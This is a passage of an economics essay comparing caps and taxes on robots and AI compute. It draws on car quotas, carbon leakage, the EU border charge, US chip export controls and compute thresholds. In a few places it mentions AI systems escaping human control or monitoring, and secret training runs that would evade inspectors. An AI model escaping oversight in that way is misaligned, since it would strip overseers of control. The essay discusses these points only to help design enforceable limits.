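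Singapore has also had to keep redefining what it counts. It sells separate certificates for small and large cars, and it used to tell them apart by engine size alone. After luxury brands began selling powerful cars with small engines, the government added a limit on power in 2014. Robot makers would have the same incentive to design machines that just fit the cheaper category.

Singapore's quota limits the number of cars, not how much they are driven. A certificate costs the same however much its owner drives, and owners who have paid so much for a car use it. The average car covers roughly 17,000 km a year, on an island about 50 km across. The government manages traffic with a separate charge. In 1975 it began charging drivers to enter the city centre, and since 1998 it has charged them electronically according to the road and the time of day, adjusting the rates to keep traffic moving.

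A government could likewise cap chips and use a separate charge for peak electricity to limit the strain on power grids. Singapore also became willing to allow more cars as its technology for charging drivers improved. In 2024 it announced up to 20,000 extra certificates over several years, equal to about 2% of its vehicles, partly because a new satellite-based system could manage the traffic.

### An auction in Shanghai and a lottery in Beijing

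Shanghai has auctioned licence plates for private cars since 1994. By the 2010s a plate often cost 80,000 to 90,000 yuan, more than a small car. The city then limited opening bids to hold the price down, which left many more bidders than plates and made winning partly a matter of luck. Beijing began a monthly lottery in 2011, offering 240,000 plates in the first year and banning their sale. The plates were free, so people with no immediate need for a car entered too, and by 2018 an applicant's chance of winning a draw was worse than one in a thousand.

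The economist Shanjun Li compared the two systems by estimating how much people in both cities would pay for a plate. He found that Beijing's lottery cost society more than 30 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in 2012, because many plates went to people who valued them little. An auction would also have raised around 20 billion yuan for the city.

In the three-firm example, suppose the government gave out the six permits by lottery, with one ticket for each of the twelve robots the firms want, and banned trading. The harm would still be $300,000. On average, the six robots would be worth about $465,000 to their owners instead of $505,000, so a fifth of the gain from the cap would be lost. The loss would be larger if each firm wanted only one robot, as most households want only one car, because a winner couldn't use its permit for the most valuable of several jobs.

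Li also found an advantage in the lottery. People who would pay the most for a plate tend to be richer and to drive more, so an auction causes more traffic and pollution per plate. In Beijing, the lottery's misallocation of plates outweighed this advantage, but the same pattern could matter for robots. The firms that bid the most for permits are likely to run their robots hardest or use them to build more robots, so each permit they win might lead to more harm than one held by a hotel.

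Like the fishers who padded their catch records, car buyers in Chinese cities acted before the rules took effect. When word of Beijing's limit spread in December 2010, buyers crowded dealerships to register cars before the deadline. Guangzhou in 2012 and Tianjin in 2013 learned from this and announced their limits only hours before imposing them. Two governments that spent a year publicly negotiating a cap on robots couldn't surprise buyers this way, so they would have to base the starting count on a date before the talks began.

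## Where would robots and compute go if only some countries limited them?

Many drivers who lost Beijing's licence-plate lottery registered cars in neighbouring provinces and drove them in Beijing, until the city restricted outside plates. When activity moves to places or forms a rule doesn't cover, economists call it leakage. The leakage rate is the share of a cut that reappears elsewhere. If a limit removes 100 robots from one country and firms add 30 in other countries as a result, the rate is 30%.

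The most familiar kind of leakage is a factory moving abroad. If carmakers in Ohio had to pay an extra $50,000 for every robot and carmakers in Mexico didn't, a company might build its next plant in Mexico and ship the cars to the United States. Ohio would then lose both the robots and the jobs alongside them.

Compute can move abroad more easily than robots because a business can use computers in another country without relocating. A warehouse needs its robots on site, but an insurer in Ohio can send a claim to an AI model running in any country with a good internet connection.

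Firms can also switch to something the rule doesn't count. They might buy wheeled robots if humanoids are capped, or consumer chips if data-centre chips are capped.

Leakage can also work through prices. Suppose the world's factories can make 20 million AI chips this year, and a US cap cuts American orders by 5 million. Chipmakers have already paid for their equipment, so they would rather lower their prices and sell the 5 million chips elsewhere than make fewer. Until they slow their expansion, nearly all of those chips would go to other countries. A limit on making chips would avoid this problem, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

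### Power stations, steel and fishing boats

The clearest measurements come from electricity. In 2009 a group of north-eastern American states capped carbon dioxide from their power stations, but they also draw power from states without a cap. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that the cap made coal plants inside the group run less and gas plants in the surrounding region run more, even though complying cost little.

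*Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an earlier version of the research, compared plants inside and outside the group before and after the cap, allowing for changes in fuel prices. Coal plants in the group used 10 percentage points less of their capacity, while gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio. By a rough calculation, higher emissions outside the group offset a quarter to a third of the apparent cut.

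This leak cut the region's total emissions by a further 3% to 5%, because the gas plants were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced. Moving data centres from a crowded power grid to one with spare capacity could also help. But moving a robot that nobody can switch off from New York to Pennsylvania would not make it less dangerous.

The evidence from manufacturing is more mixed. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated how much carbon went into the goods that European countries traded, and looked for a shift towards imports in industries where the EU's cap cost more. They found no evidence of leakage using any of four measures of that cost. Manufacturers got most of their permits free in those years, so they had little reason to leave.

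More detailed French data do show leakage. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) found that the share of regulated materials French firms bought outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points as the cap tightened during the 2010s. The systematic review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* also found leakage in American electricity and in where companies chose to invest, but mixed results for trade in goods.

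Fishing boats can move more easily than steelworks. In 2010 New England gave cooperatives of fishers, called sectors, shares of the catch of cod, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish, which let them leave the fishing to some of their members. By 2011, 448 of the 819 members were inactive, with time and boats to spare. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014), in *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, tested whether they went fishing further south, in the Mid-Atlantic, by comparing them with fishers there who had never landed the New England species.

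Inactive members landed an estimated 1,296 pounds more Mid-Atlantic fish in each four-month period than they would have without the programme. Members as a whole earned an estimated $5,050 more per period from those fish. Cunningham and colleagues also reran the analysis as if the programme had begun in 2008, when it should have had no effect. Several of their other estimates failed this test, and the results changed with the definition of an affected fisher, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from power stations. The effect was fairly clear for summer flounder and scup, which crews catch with the same nets as the New England fish and can sell to similar buyers.

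These boats probably didn't raise the total catch, because the Mid-Atlantic had its own catch limits. They took fish that local crews would have caught. Similarly, robots that moved from one capped country to another would use up permits there without adding to the total, but a move from a high-tax country to a low-tax one could add robots. Alaska had already dealt with roaming boats by limiting some of them to their past share of the catch in other fisheries. A government could limit how fast a company under its cap expands abroad in the same way.

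Leakage was clearest where firms already had most of what they needed. Power lines already joined the states, and many of the boats had the right nets and permits. A robot factory takes at least six months to build even in China, but a company can send a question to a foreign data centre in less than a second. We should therefore expect a limit on compute to leak much faster than a limit on robots, at least until robots can build factories themselves.

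### Does a cap or a tax push more work abroad?

In the original robot example, the government caps the number at 50 million or charges $50,000 for each. Suppose firms can also use robots in a country with no limit, but shipping, delays and management add $60,000 per robot. While a permit costs $50,000, no firm moves its work there.

If robots turn out to be worth $16,000 more than expected, the permit price rises toward $66,000. At $60,000, firms start using foreign robots instead of bidding for permits, so the price stops there, with 50 million robots at home and 6 million abroad. Under the tax, the charge for a robot at home stays at $50,000, so no firms switch to foreign robots.

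If foreign robots do as much harm as robots at home, using them is very wasteful. Permit payments go to the treasury, which can spend them on something useful, but the $360 billion that firms spend on working from abroad is used up. Leakage raises the loss under the cap from $80 billion to about $373 billion, while the loss under the tax stays at $28.8 billion.

The tax does worse if working from abroad is cheap. The table adds a case in which it costs only $40,000 more per robot.

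| Extra cost of a robot abroad | Value of a robot | Under the cap | Under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $16,000 above forecast | 50 million at home, 6 million abroad | 66 million at home |
| $60,000 | As forecast | 50 million at home | 50 million at home |
| $60,000 | $16,000 below forecast | 50 million at home | 34 million at home |
| $40,000 | $16,000 above forecast | 50 million at home, 26 million abroad | 76 million abroad |
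| $40,000 | As forecast | 50 million at home, 10 million abroad | 60 million abroad |
| $40,000 | $16,000 below forecast | 50 million at home | 44 million abroad |

When leaving costs $40,000, every firm leaves to avoid a $50,000 tax, and the treasury collects nothing. The cap keeps 50 million robots at home because the price of a permit falls to $40,000 or less. A tax protects a country from sudden departures in a boom only if its rate is below the cost of leaving. A tax set above that cost does more damage than a cap, because the price of a permit can fall. Real firms would face different costs of leaving, so some would leave under either policy and the difference between the two would be smaller.

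Short price spikes matter less for factories than for compute. A carmaker choosing a site for the next 20 years cares mostly about the average price it expects to pay. A company renting chips by the hour can react to this week's price, so a cap that makes compute prices volatile could send work abroad whenever demand jumped.

### The EU's charge at the border

The EU used to discourage companies from leaving by giving them free permits. It is now replacing these with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full legal effect in January 2026. It covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making the goods, at the price of an EU permit. If making a ton of foreign steel caused two tons of emissions, the importer would owe about €150 at the first official price of about €75 per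 ton, less any carbon price the steelmaker had already paid at home. The EU is phasing the charge in as free permits disappear, so importers won't pay the full amount until 2034.

Under a cap, the border charge has to change with the permit price. The EU based its 2026 certificate prices on quarterly averages, so a company that imported steel in March 2026 owed about €75 a ton of carbon when a permit cost about €64. From February 2027 the certificate price will change weekly, according to S&P Global. A country with a flat tax on robots could charge the same rate at the border all year.

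Foreign producers can easily reduce what they owe under the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) by sending Europe their cleanest goods. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder 2026), a report for Chinese companies from the climate group Sandbag, estimates that Chinese exporters' goods would incur about €1.4 billion a year in charges by 2034 if they were as carbon-intensive as the national average, but about €300 million if China sent Europe its cleanest products. In the second case, exporters would gain €147 million overall, because the price of these goods in Europe would rise. China sells Europe only 0.8% of its flat steel, and a single low-carbon plant, with scrap added, could supply almost all of that, so China could keep making the rest of its steel as before.

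Exporters could do the same with robots. A company could use its least automated factory to make cars for a country with a border charge, and run robots day and night in its other factories. Customs officers can't tell from looking at a car how many robots built it, so inspectors would have to visit factories abroad, as verifiers now do for the EU's carbon charge.

Companies can also avoid the charge by importing a finished product instead of the steel in it. The European Commission proposed adding 180 products further down the supply chain, and on 1 December 2026 governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to widen and strengthen the charge, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Since robots and AI help to make almost everything, a border charge on them would need to cover far more products.

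### Taxing AI where people use it

AI services don't pass through customs, so Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their token tax in the customer's country. If someone in Greece uses an AI service run from a data centre in a low-tax country, Greece gets the tax, so the AI company can't avoid it by moving its servers.

This closes one gap but leaves a large one, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax. A government that wanted to protect those jobs could extend the tax to businesses, but the insurer could then have a company abroad process its claims with untaxed AI. To stop that, the government would need a charge on imported services and would have to guess how much AI went into each one.

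A company can also avoid a token tax by running an open model on its own chips, since no AI provider bills it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues call for research on tracking such companies, perhaps through an international register of advanced chips. A tax on computing operations would be easier to audit and would cover these private models. But a country can collect it only where the chips are, so it would encourage companies to put chips elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, which makes sense because each covers the other's main gap.

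Small countries might not be free to set their own limits or taxes. When European governments taxed large digital companies, the United States threatened tariffs in return, and Irwin and colleagues worry that the United States or China could block a token tax in the same way. They suggest that a group of countries act together, since the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Irwin's October 2026 INET Oxford seminar, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, described many of the technical, economic and legal questions about such a tax as unanswered.

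### Quotas and fees on American chips

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, and its export controls are the best record of how people get around a limit on compute. The controls are meant to hold back one country rather than slow everyone down, but the ways around a general limit are the same.

Companies in third countries could buy chips and resell them to China, or rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to stop both with a rule that sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and the roughly 120 countries in between each got a quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Small orders didn't count toward the quota, and trusted companies could apply for larger allowances. An American cloud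 company with such approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and couldn't put more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The quotas angered governments that considered themselves friends of the United States, and chipmakers argued that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Countries also had no way to trade quotas, so if Poland had wanted 80,000 chips and Portugal only 20,000, Poland could not have used Portugal's spare quota.

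In August 2025 the US government tried charging companies to export AI chips. Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from selling weaker AI chips in China in return for export licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected the money as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing. The US government can therefore cap chip exports much more simply than it can tax them.

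The fee did little to limit sales, because a company that wants a $30,000 chip badly enough will pay $37,500 for it. The US government still required licences, and in January 2026 it capped H200 sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips, which probably reduced purchases more than the fee did.

Nvidia processors have ended up in China despite the ban on selling them there, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside the US* (Rainey, 2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that the United States now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Enforcing this rule means checking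 who uses a chip, which is harder than checking where it is because a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

The next day, 20 November, Trump said at a press conference that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, then that they could but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He singled out a planned data centre in Finland. He gave no rate and hadn't yet told his own officials, according to Daly and Cooper (2026) in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will be penalized*.

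How much the tax differs from the ban depends on its rate. Suppose a data centre in Finland would earn a company $2 billion more than the same one in Texas. The company would still build in Finland if the tax were $1 billion, but a $3 billion tax would stop it, as a ban would. Trump wants more data centres at home, so his aim is the opposite of slowing AI down. But a government that did limit compute at home would need a similar rule, or its companies would build in other countries. The rule would also need exceptions for a scheme like Plan A's, which might put America's new data centres in Mongolia.

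### One price or many quotas?

Countries could avoid most leakage by adopting the same limit. In 2014 Weitzman argued that they would find it easier to agree on one price for carbon than on a quota for each country. Negotiators would have to settle only one number, and each country would have a reason to choose a high one because it would apply to all the others too.

Suppose ten identical countries have robots, and each robot does $5,000 of harm in every one of them, or $50,000 in total. A country that acts alone will tax each robot $5,000, because it ignores the harm to the other nine. If all ten must charge the same rate, each wants $50,000, because a higher rate reduces the number of robots in all ten countries instead of one. Quotas don't create this incentive, because every country would like a large quota for itself and small ones for the others.

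The argument is weaker for military danger. If a country mostly fears its rival's robots, it wants a high tax on the rival and a low one on itself. A common tax also wouldn't narrow the gap in robot numbers. If robots are cheaper to build and easier to use in China, as they seem to be now, Chinese firms would own many more of them even after paying the same tax.

The bigger problem is that a government could quietly refund the tax to its own firms through cheap land, easy loans and generous public contracts. A state-owned company would be paying the tax to its own owner. To detect such refunds, the other side would have to audit a whole country's industrial policy. The EU already faces a small version of this problem because importers can deduct any carbon price paid abroad from its carbon border charge. Neder expects Chinese companies to get only very small discounts because China gives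 out carbon permits free.

Inspectors checking a cap would need a rule for compute owned or used across borders. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The chips could count against the cap of the country where they stand, the country of the owner or the country of the user. Counting by location is the easiest to check but lets American and Chinese companies expand in Malaysia, unless Malaysia has a cap too. Counting by user closes that gap but requires inspectors to see the data centre's customer records.

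The US and China could divide a cap equally or in proportion to their installed robots, their populations, or the size of their economies. The table applies each rule to 160 million robots, twice Plan A's American cap for 2032. The figures are rounded.

| Rule for dividing 160 million robots | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 16 million | 144 million |
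| Population | 32 million | 128 million |
| Output, allowing for lower prices in China | 70 million | 90 million |
| Equal shares | 80 million | 80 million |
| Output at market exchange rates | 100 million | 60 million |

No rule for dividing a cap between the United States and China is obviously right, and each can make a respectable argument for the one it prefers. Even a rule based on economic output would favour one or the other depending on how you compare prices. The United States has far more compute than China, so the two might agree to a large American share of compute in exchange for a large Chinese share of robots, but each would then have to accept its rival's lead in something it feared.

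If the United States and China could sell permits to each other, the way permits were split between them would mainly decide who got the money. Suppose the United States received 16 million permits and its firms wanted 80 million robots. At $50,000 per permit, they would need to buy 64 million from China for $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of what the American economy produced in 2025. Congress would be very unlikely to agree to that. Under a common tax, each treasury would keep what its own firms paid, so the countries wouldn't have to negotiate such a transfer.

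Governments have agreed on unequal caps before. In 1922 the United States and Britain agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each, and Japan agreed to a limit of 315,000 tons. The treaty capped the size of a cruiser but not the number of them, so the three navies built cruisers instead, and another treaty limited those in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

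## How fast would a cap or a tax lose its grip?

Even if every country adopted the same limit and nobody broke it, the limit would weaken as the machines improved. Officials can cap or tax only what they can count, such as robots or chips, but the harm depends on what those machines can do. Canada had the same problem when it limited halibut licences.

### What would officials count?

The simplest way to cap or tax robots is to count them. Suppose each robot needs a $50,000 permit or incurs a $50,000 tax, and a firm can do a job with ten small robots or with one large robot that costs $300,000 more than the ten together. The firm buys the large robot because it avoids nine charges, or $450,000. The same number of people lose their jobs, and the firm has wasted the extra $300,000 on a machine it would not otherwise have chosen. Under a cap, other firms can also use the nine spare permits,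 so the total amount of work that robots do goes up.

Officials could count working capacity instead, for example how much weight a robot can move in an hour. The large robot would then need as many permits as the ten small ones. But a surgical robot moves almost no weight, so it would need almost no permits even if it replaced a highly paid surgeon.

Counting the human tasks that robots take over comes closest to measuring the harm to jobs, but firms often redesign the work, which makes such tasks hard to count. In some warehouses, people walk to the shelves to collect goods. If robots carry the shelves to the packers instead, half the staff may lose their jobs, although no robot does anything that a person used to do. A new company that opens with robots has no former workers whose tasks could be counted.

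For compute, H100-equivalents already adjust for faster chips, but the adjustment depends on the number format used to compare them. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, while developers often train models with 16-bit numbers. Older chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, that Nvidia's new Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit. A Rubin chip that matched an H100 at 16-bit work would therefore count as 2.2 H100s, and a company that trained on such chips in 16-bit would use up its permits more than twice as fast as the work justified.

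A tax on operations would raise less as models became more efficient. Irwin and colleagues imagine a company that halves the operations its model needs to write the same website. The model replaces as much human work as before, but the tax raises half as much. Officials would also have to decide which operations count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, reports that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, whereas the EU's AI law also includes later training and the generation of artificial training data. A company that used 80 units in pretraining and 40 afterwards would be under a limit of 100 by one method and over it by the other.

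Irwin and colleagues prefer to count tokens. They say the tax would stay the same after the improvement because the website would still take the same number of tokens. But they would set the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would stay the same only if the price of a token did too. Astral Codex Ten says that price falls by 98% a year. At that rate, $100 worth of AI use would cost $2 a year later, and a 10% tax on it would fall from $10 to 20 cents. A fixed charge per token would avoid this. But different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a company could lower its bill by packing more text into each token.

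Electricity is the easiest of these to measure, because data centres already have meters. But if a new chip does twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the same cap on electricity allows twice as much computing. An electricity cap therefore suits a government worried about its power grid much better than one worried about AI itself.

### A tax on chips that get cheaper

Astral Codex Ten also says that the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year. A 100% tax doubles the price, and two years of falling prices cancel the increase, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.98. If the figure instead means that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, cancelling the increase takes a little over two and a half years.

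The table follows an H100-equivalent that costs $30,000 today. It compares a 100% tax with a fixed $30,000 charge and shows the tax that would keep the total price at $60,000.

| Year | Price before tax | Total price with a 100% tax | Total price with a $30,000 charge | Tax that keeps the total at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 (100%) |
| 1 | $21,000 | $42,000 | $51,000 | $39,000 (186%) |
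| 2 | $14,700 | $29,400 | $44,700 | $45,300 (308%) |
| 3 | $10,290 | $20,580 | $40,290 | $49,710 (483%) |
| 4 | $7,203 | $14,406 | $37,203 | $52,797 (733%) |

Under a percentage tax, the price still falls by 30% a year, so the tax delays the growth curve without flattening it. A fixed charge slows the fall, because the total price can never go below $30,000.

The delay in computing power is probably shorter than the two years prices take to recover. If doubling the price halved the compute firms use, they would make up the loss in nine months at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. The delay would be close to two years only if falling prices were the sole reason for the growth.

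On the same assumption, cheaper chips explain growth of about 43% a year. The remaining growth, about 75% a year, comes from firms wanting more compute at any given price. To hold growth to one doubling a year, the government would have to let the total price, including tax, fall by only 12.5% a year instead of 30%. The tax would be $31,500 after one year, $31,200 after two and $29,900 after three, so a fixed charge of about $30,000 would come close to holding growth at that rate. To stop growth altogether, the total price would have to rise 75% every year, and by the third year the tax would be about $311,000 on a chip that cost $10,000.

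Any such schedule depends on a guess about how buyers respond to prices. If the guess is wrong, growth will be faster or slower than the government planned. Under a cap, the permit price adjusts by itself.

Cheaper robots would weaken a robot tax much less if the tax were as high as Plan A's permit price. With a $200,000 charge, a firm would pay $300,000 for a $100,000 robot, and it would still pay $200,000 if robots became free to make. The bigger risk to the tax is that each robot becomes more useful.

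### A cap on chips that do more each year

Better software lets the same chips train a more capable model, which weakens a cap even when the number of chips stays the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same training recipe, so the comparison shows how much a model improves with extra compute. Ho and colleagues credited the improvement in leading models that compute didn't explain to better algorithms.

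By one estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the effective computing power of a fixed number of chips doubles in under five months. A million chips could do the work of 6 million after one year and 36 million after two. Under Plan A's cap, which allows the number of chips to grow fourfold a year, effective computing power would grow 24-fold a year. To keep it from more than doubling each year, a government would have to cut the number of chips by two-thirds every year.

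The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranges from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family Ho and colleagues use. The estimate also concerns training, and the gain may differ when a finished model answers queries. Leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year on their scale. Under their central estimate, better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, so a freeze on training compute would have slowed progress by a little less than half.

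A cap might weaken more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests, because some new algorithms help mostly in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and an enormous one four times as efficient. If a cap kept training runs from growing, companies would gain less from techniques like this. Davidson thinks the effect on how fast software could improve itself is probably small.

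Better software probably weakens a tax on chips more than a cap. If a chip can do six times as much work, a $30,000 tax per chip amounts to $5,000 for the work one chip used to do, so firms will want more chips. A cap at least keeps the number of chips the same.

### Training below the threshold

Anthropic gave some of the strongest evidence on this point in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

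This matters because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models need extra safety measures. Anthropic now recommends lowering it to 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the statement more credible than if the company had asked for a rule that spared it.

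But Anthropic was talking about most of its models, and Nesov points out that the largest may well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and further training. A cap on a company's total compute would therefore hold it back more than a threshold for single training runs.

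The statement raises a problem for Plan A, which would make companies publish their algorithms. The reason, backslashN explains, is that only inspected data centres would have enough chips to use them. If training takes less compute than the plan assumes, a secret project needs fewer chips, and another commenter concludes that the pause couldn't last as long.

A rough calculation suggests that a cap on computing power could become hard to enforce within two years. An H100 running at its full rated speed would take about 1,600 years to do 10²⁶ operations. If real training reached a third of that speed, a project would need about 4,800 H100s for a year, out of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world. If the number of chips needed for the same result then fell sixfold a year, 800 would be enough a year later, and about 130 the year after. At $30,000 each, 130 chips cost $4 million, and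 inspectors would be unlikely to find every group of that size. This would be dangerous only if 10²⁶ operations were enough to train a dangerous model in the first place, and nobody knows how many operations that takes.

The sixfold figure may also be out of date. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to the evaluation group METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, a sixfold improvement would take six months, and the effective power of a fixed number of chips would double in a little over two months.

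### Could a government limit ability directly?

If the link between compute and ability is this loose, a government could try to limit what the models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

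Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 机器之心, he gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than its o3 and so was the better model by that measure. But o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. A limit between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

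Kaplan also warns that companies could easily make their loss look worse, because customers don't pay for it. He would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI does by itself. These would probably track the danger better than a count of chips, but they would be harder to turn into permits. A government can't divide the ability to escape monitoring into units and auction them, as it can with the right to run a million chips.

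### Do robots improve as fast?

Ho and colleagues' estimate seems to have no equivalent for robots. Better software can also make robots more productive, but their bodies limit the gain. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that starts with the same hours can do at most about 4.4 times as much by running day and night. After that, its owner can get more out of it only by making it faster or giving it more valuable work. Better software might raise a packing robot from 60 boxes an hour to 120, but its motors would eventually limit its speed.

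Software could matter more by letting robots do new jobs. An overnight update might teach a million warehouse robots to clean hotel rooms, and a cap on the number of robots would not stop it. So a robot cap might hold fairly well for years and then weaken suddenly, whereas a compute cap would weaken steadily. Counting working capacity instead of robots would correct for longer hours and faster arms, but not for new skills.

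Robot makers can also change the hardware, as in the earlier example of the large robot. But a new design needs a new factory line, while new software can reach every robot in a day.

### Checking before or collecting afterwards

A government could require owners to get a permit before running a robot or chip, as Singapore does with cars. Taxes, by contrast, are usually collected months after the activity. That is good enough for petrol, because paying late does no extra damage, but a fine does little good after an AI system has escaped human control.

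In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi objects to a proposed tax on requests to language models because tax authorities act far more slowly than AI systems do, and because the tax would have to make up most of the cost of using AI to gain more than a little time.

Penalties are also limited by what a company can pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets might run up a tax bill of $200 million in the hope of building something worth billions. If it failed, it would go bankrupt and the government would never collect most of the tax.

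This advantage depends more on what the rule covers than on whether it is a cap or a tax. A government can tax chips when they are sold and refuse to register a chip until the buyer has paid. Under a cap on operations or tokens, as under Europe's cap on emissions, companies would report their use and hand in permits later. If speed matters, the government should limit the machines rather than their use. thezvi also suggests taxing graphics chips, which would create a system for tracking them, or taxing training runs at rates that rise with their size.

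Irwin and colleagues would rely on cloud companies to check how many tokens an AI company had sold. The AI company controls how its model splits text into tokens, and could report too few or leave out reasoning that customers never see. The cloud company would therefore compare the reports with its own records. If they didn't match, the government would tax the AI company on the average use of that kind of model, and as a last resort it would send auditors to look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues say that auditors would have to look inside models now, because researchers haven't yet made the two easier methods reliable. When one company owns both the model and the data centre, as Google does, the company being taxed also keeps the records used to check its reports.

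### What is known about tracking chips

Plan A would track chips from the factory to the data centre. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop them. Until that software was ready, the two governments would use simpler kill switches.

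Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Despite those rules, a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. If chip prices fell 30% a year, a 3% increase would disappear in a month.

The US government already requires some tracking of chips. In January 2026, as part of its plan to allow sales of certain chips to China, it began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to make sure those customers check their own customers. An outside laboratory must also confirm that a chip is no faster than its maker says. These checks could help enforce a cap, but they don't prove that one would work, because smugglers have still found ways around American export controls.

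Chips are easier to track than robots, because few factories can make advanced chips and most owners keep them together in large data centres. Robots will be spread over millions of workplaces. Inspectors could start with precision reducers, because humanoids need these gears and the supply is short. That would work only until robot makers found a substitute or robots could make the gears themselves.

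### Phones and laptops

A limit on AI chips leaves out the billions of ordinary chips in phones and computers. Training a frontier model on them would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to a Plan A estimate that Astral Codex Ten cites. Nobody could gather that many in secret. Small chips also work together inefficiently over the internet. The largest training run spread over many places was only about 0.1% the size of a frontier run, and it used AI chips.

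Astral Codex Ten sees little urgency because, at the current growth rate, consumer hardware will not reach twice its present level until the mid-2030s. That estimate leaves out better algorithms. If the compute needed to train a model as good as today's best falls sixfold a year, the share of the world's phones and computers needed to train it falls from 5–10% to about 1–2% after one year, and to less than 0.3% after two. A popular app could reach that many devices, though they would still number in the millions. Slow connections between phones would then be the main limit on using them for secret training.

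People can also use consumer hardware to run an already trained model, which takes much less computing than training one. A company could run a downloaded model on a room of gaming computers without needing AI chips, so it wouldn't pay the tax on them or buy a permit. The higher the tax or permit price, the more attractive this would become. Plan A would stop companies from training new models for public download after 2030, but it wouldn't try to remove the ones people already had.

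## Can a cap and a tax be combined, and how often should they be reset?

Better software and cheaper hardware weaken any limit on robots or compute, so a government would have to keep revising it. A rule that adjusts automatically needs less revising, and economists have designed several such rules that combine a cap with a tax.

### A cap with a floor and a ceiling

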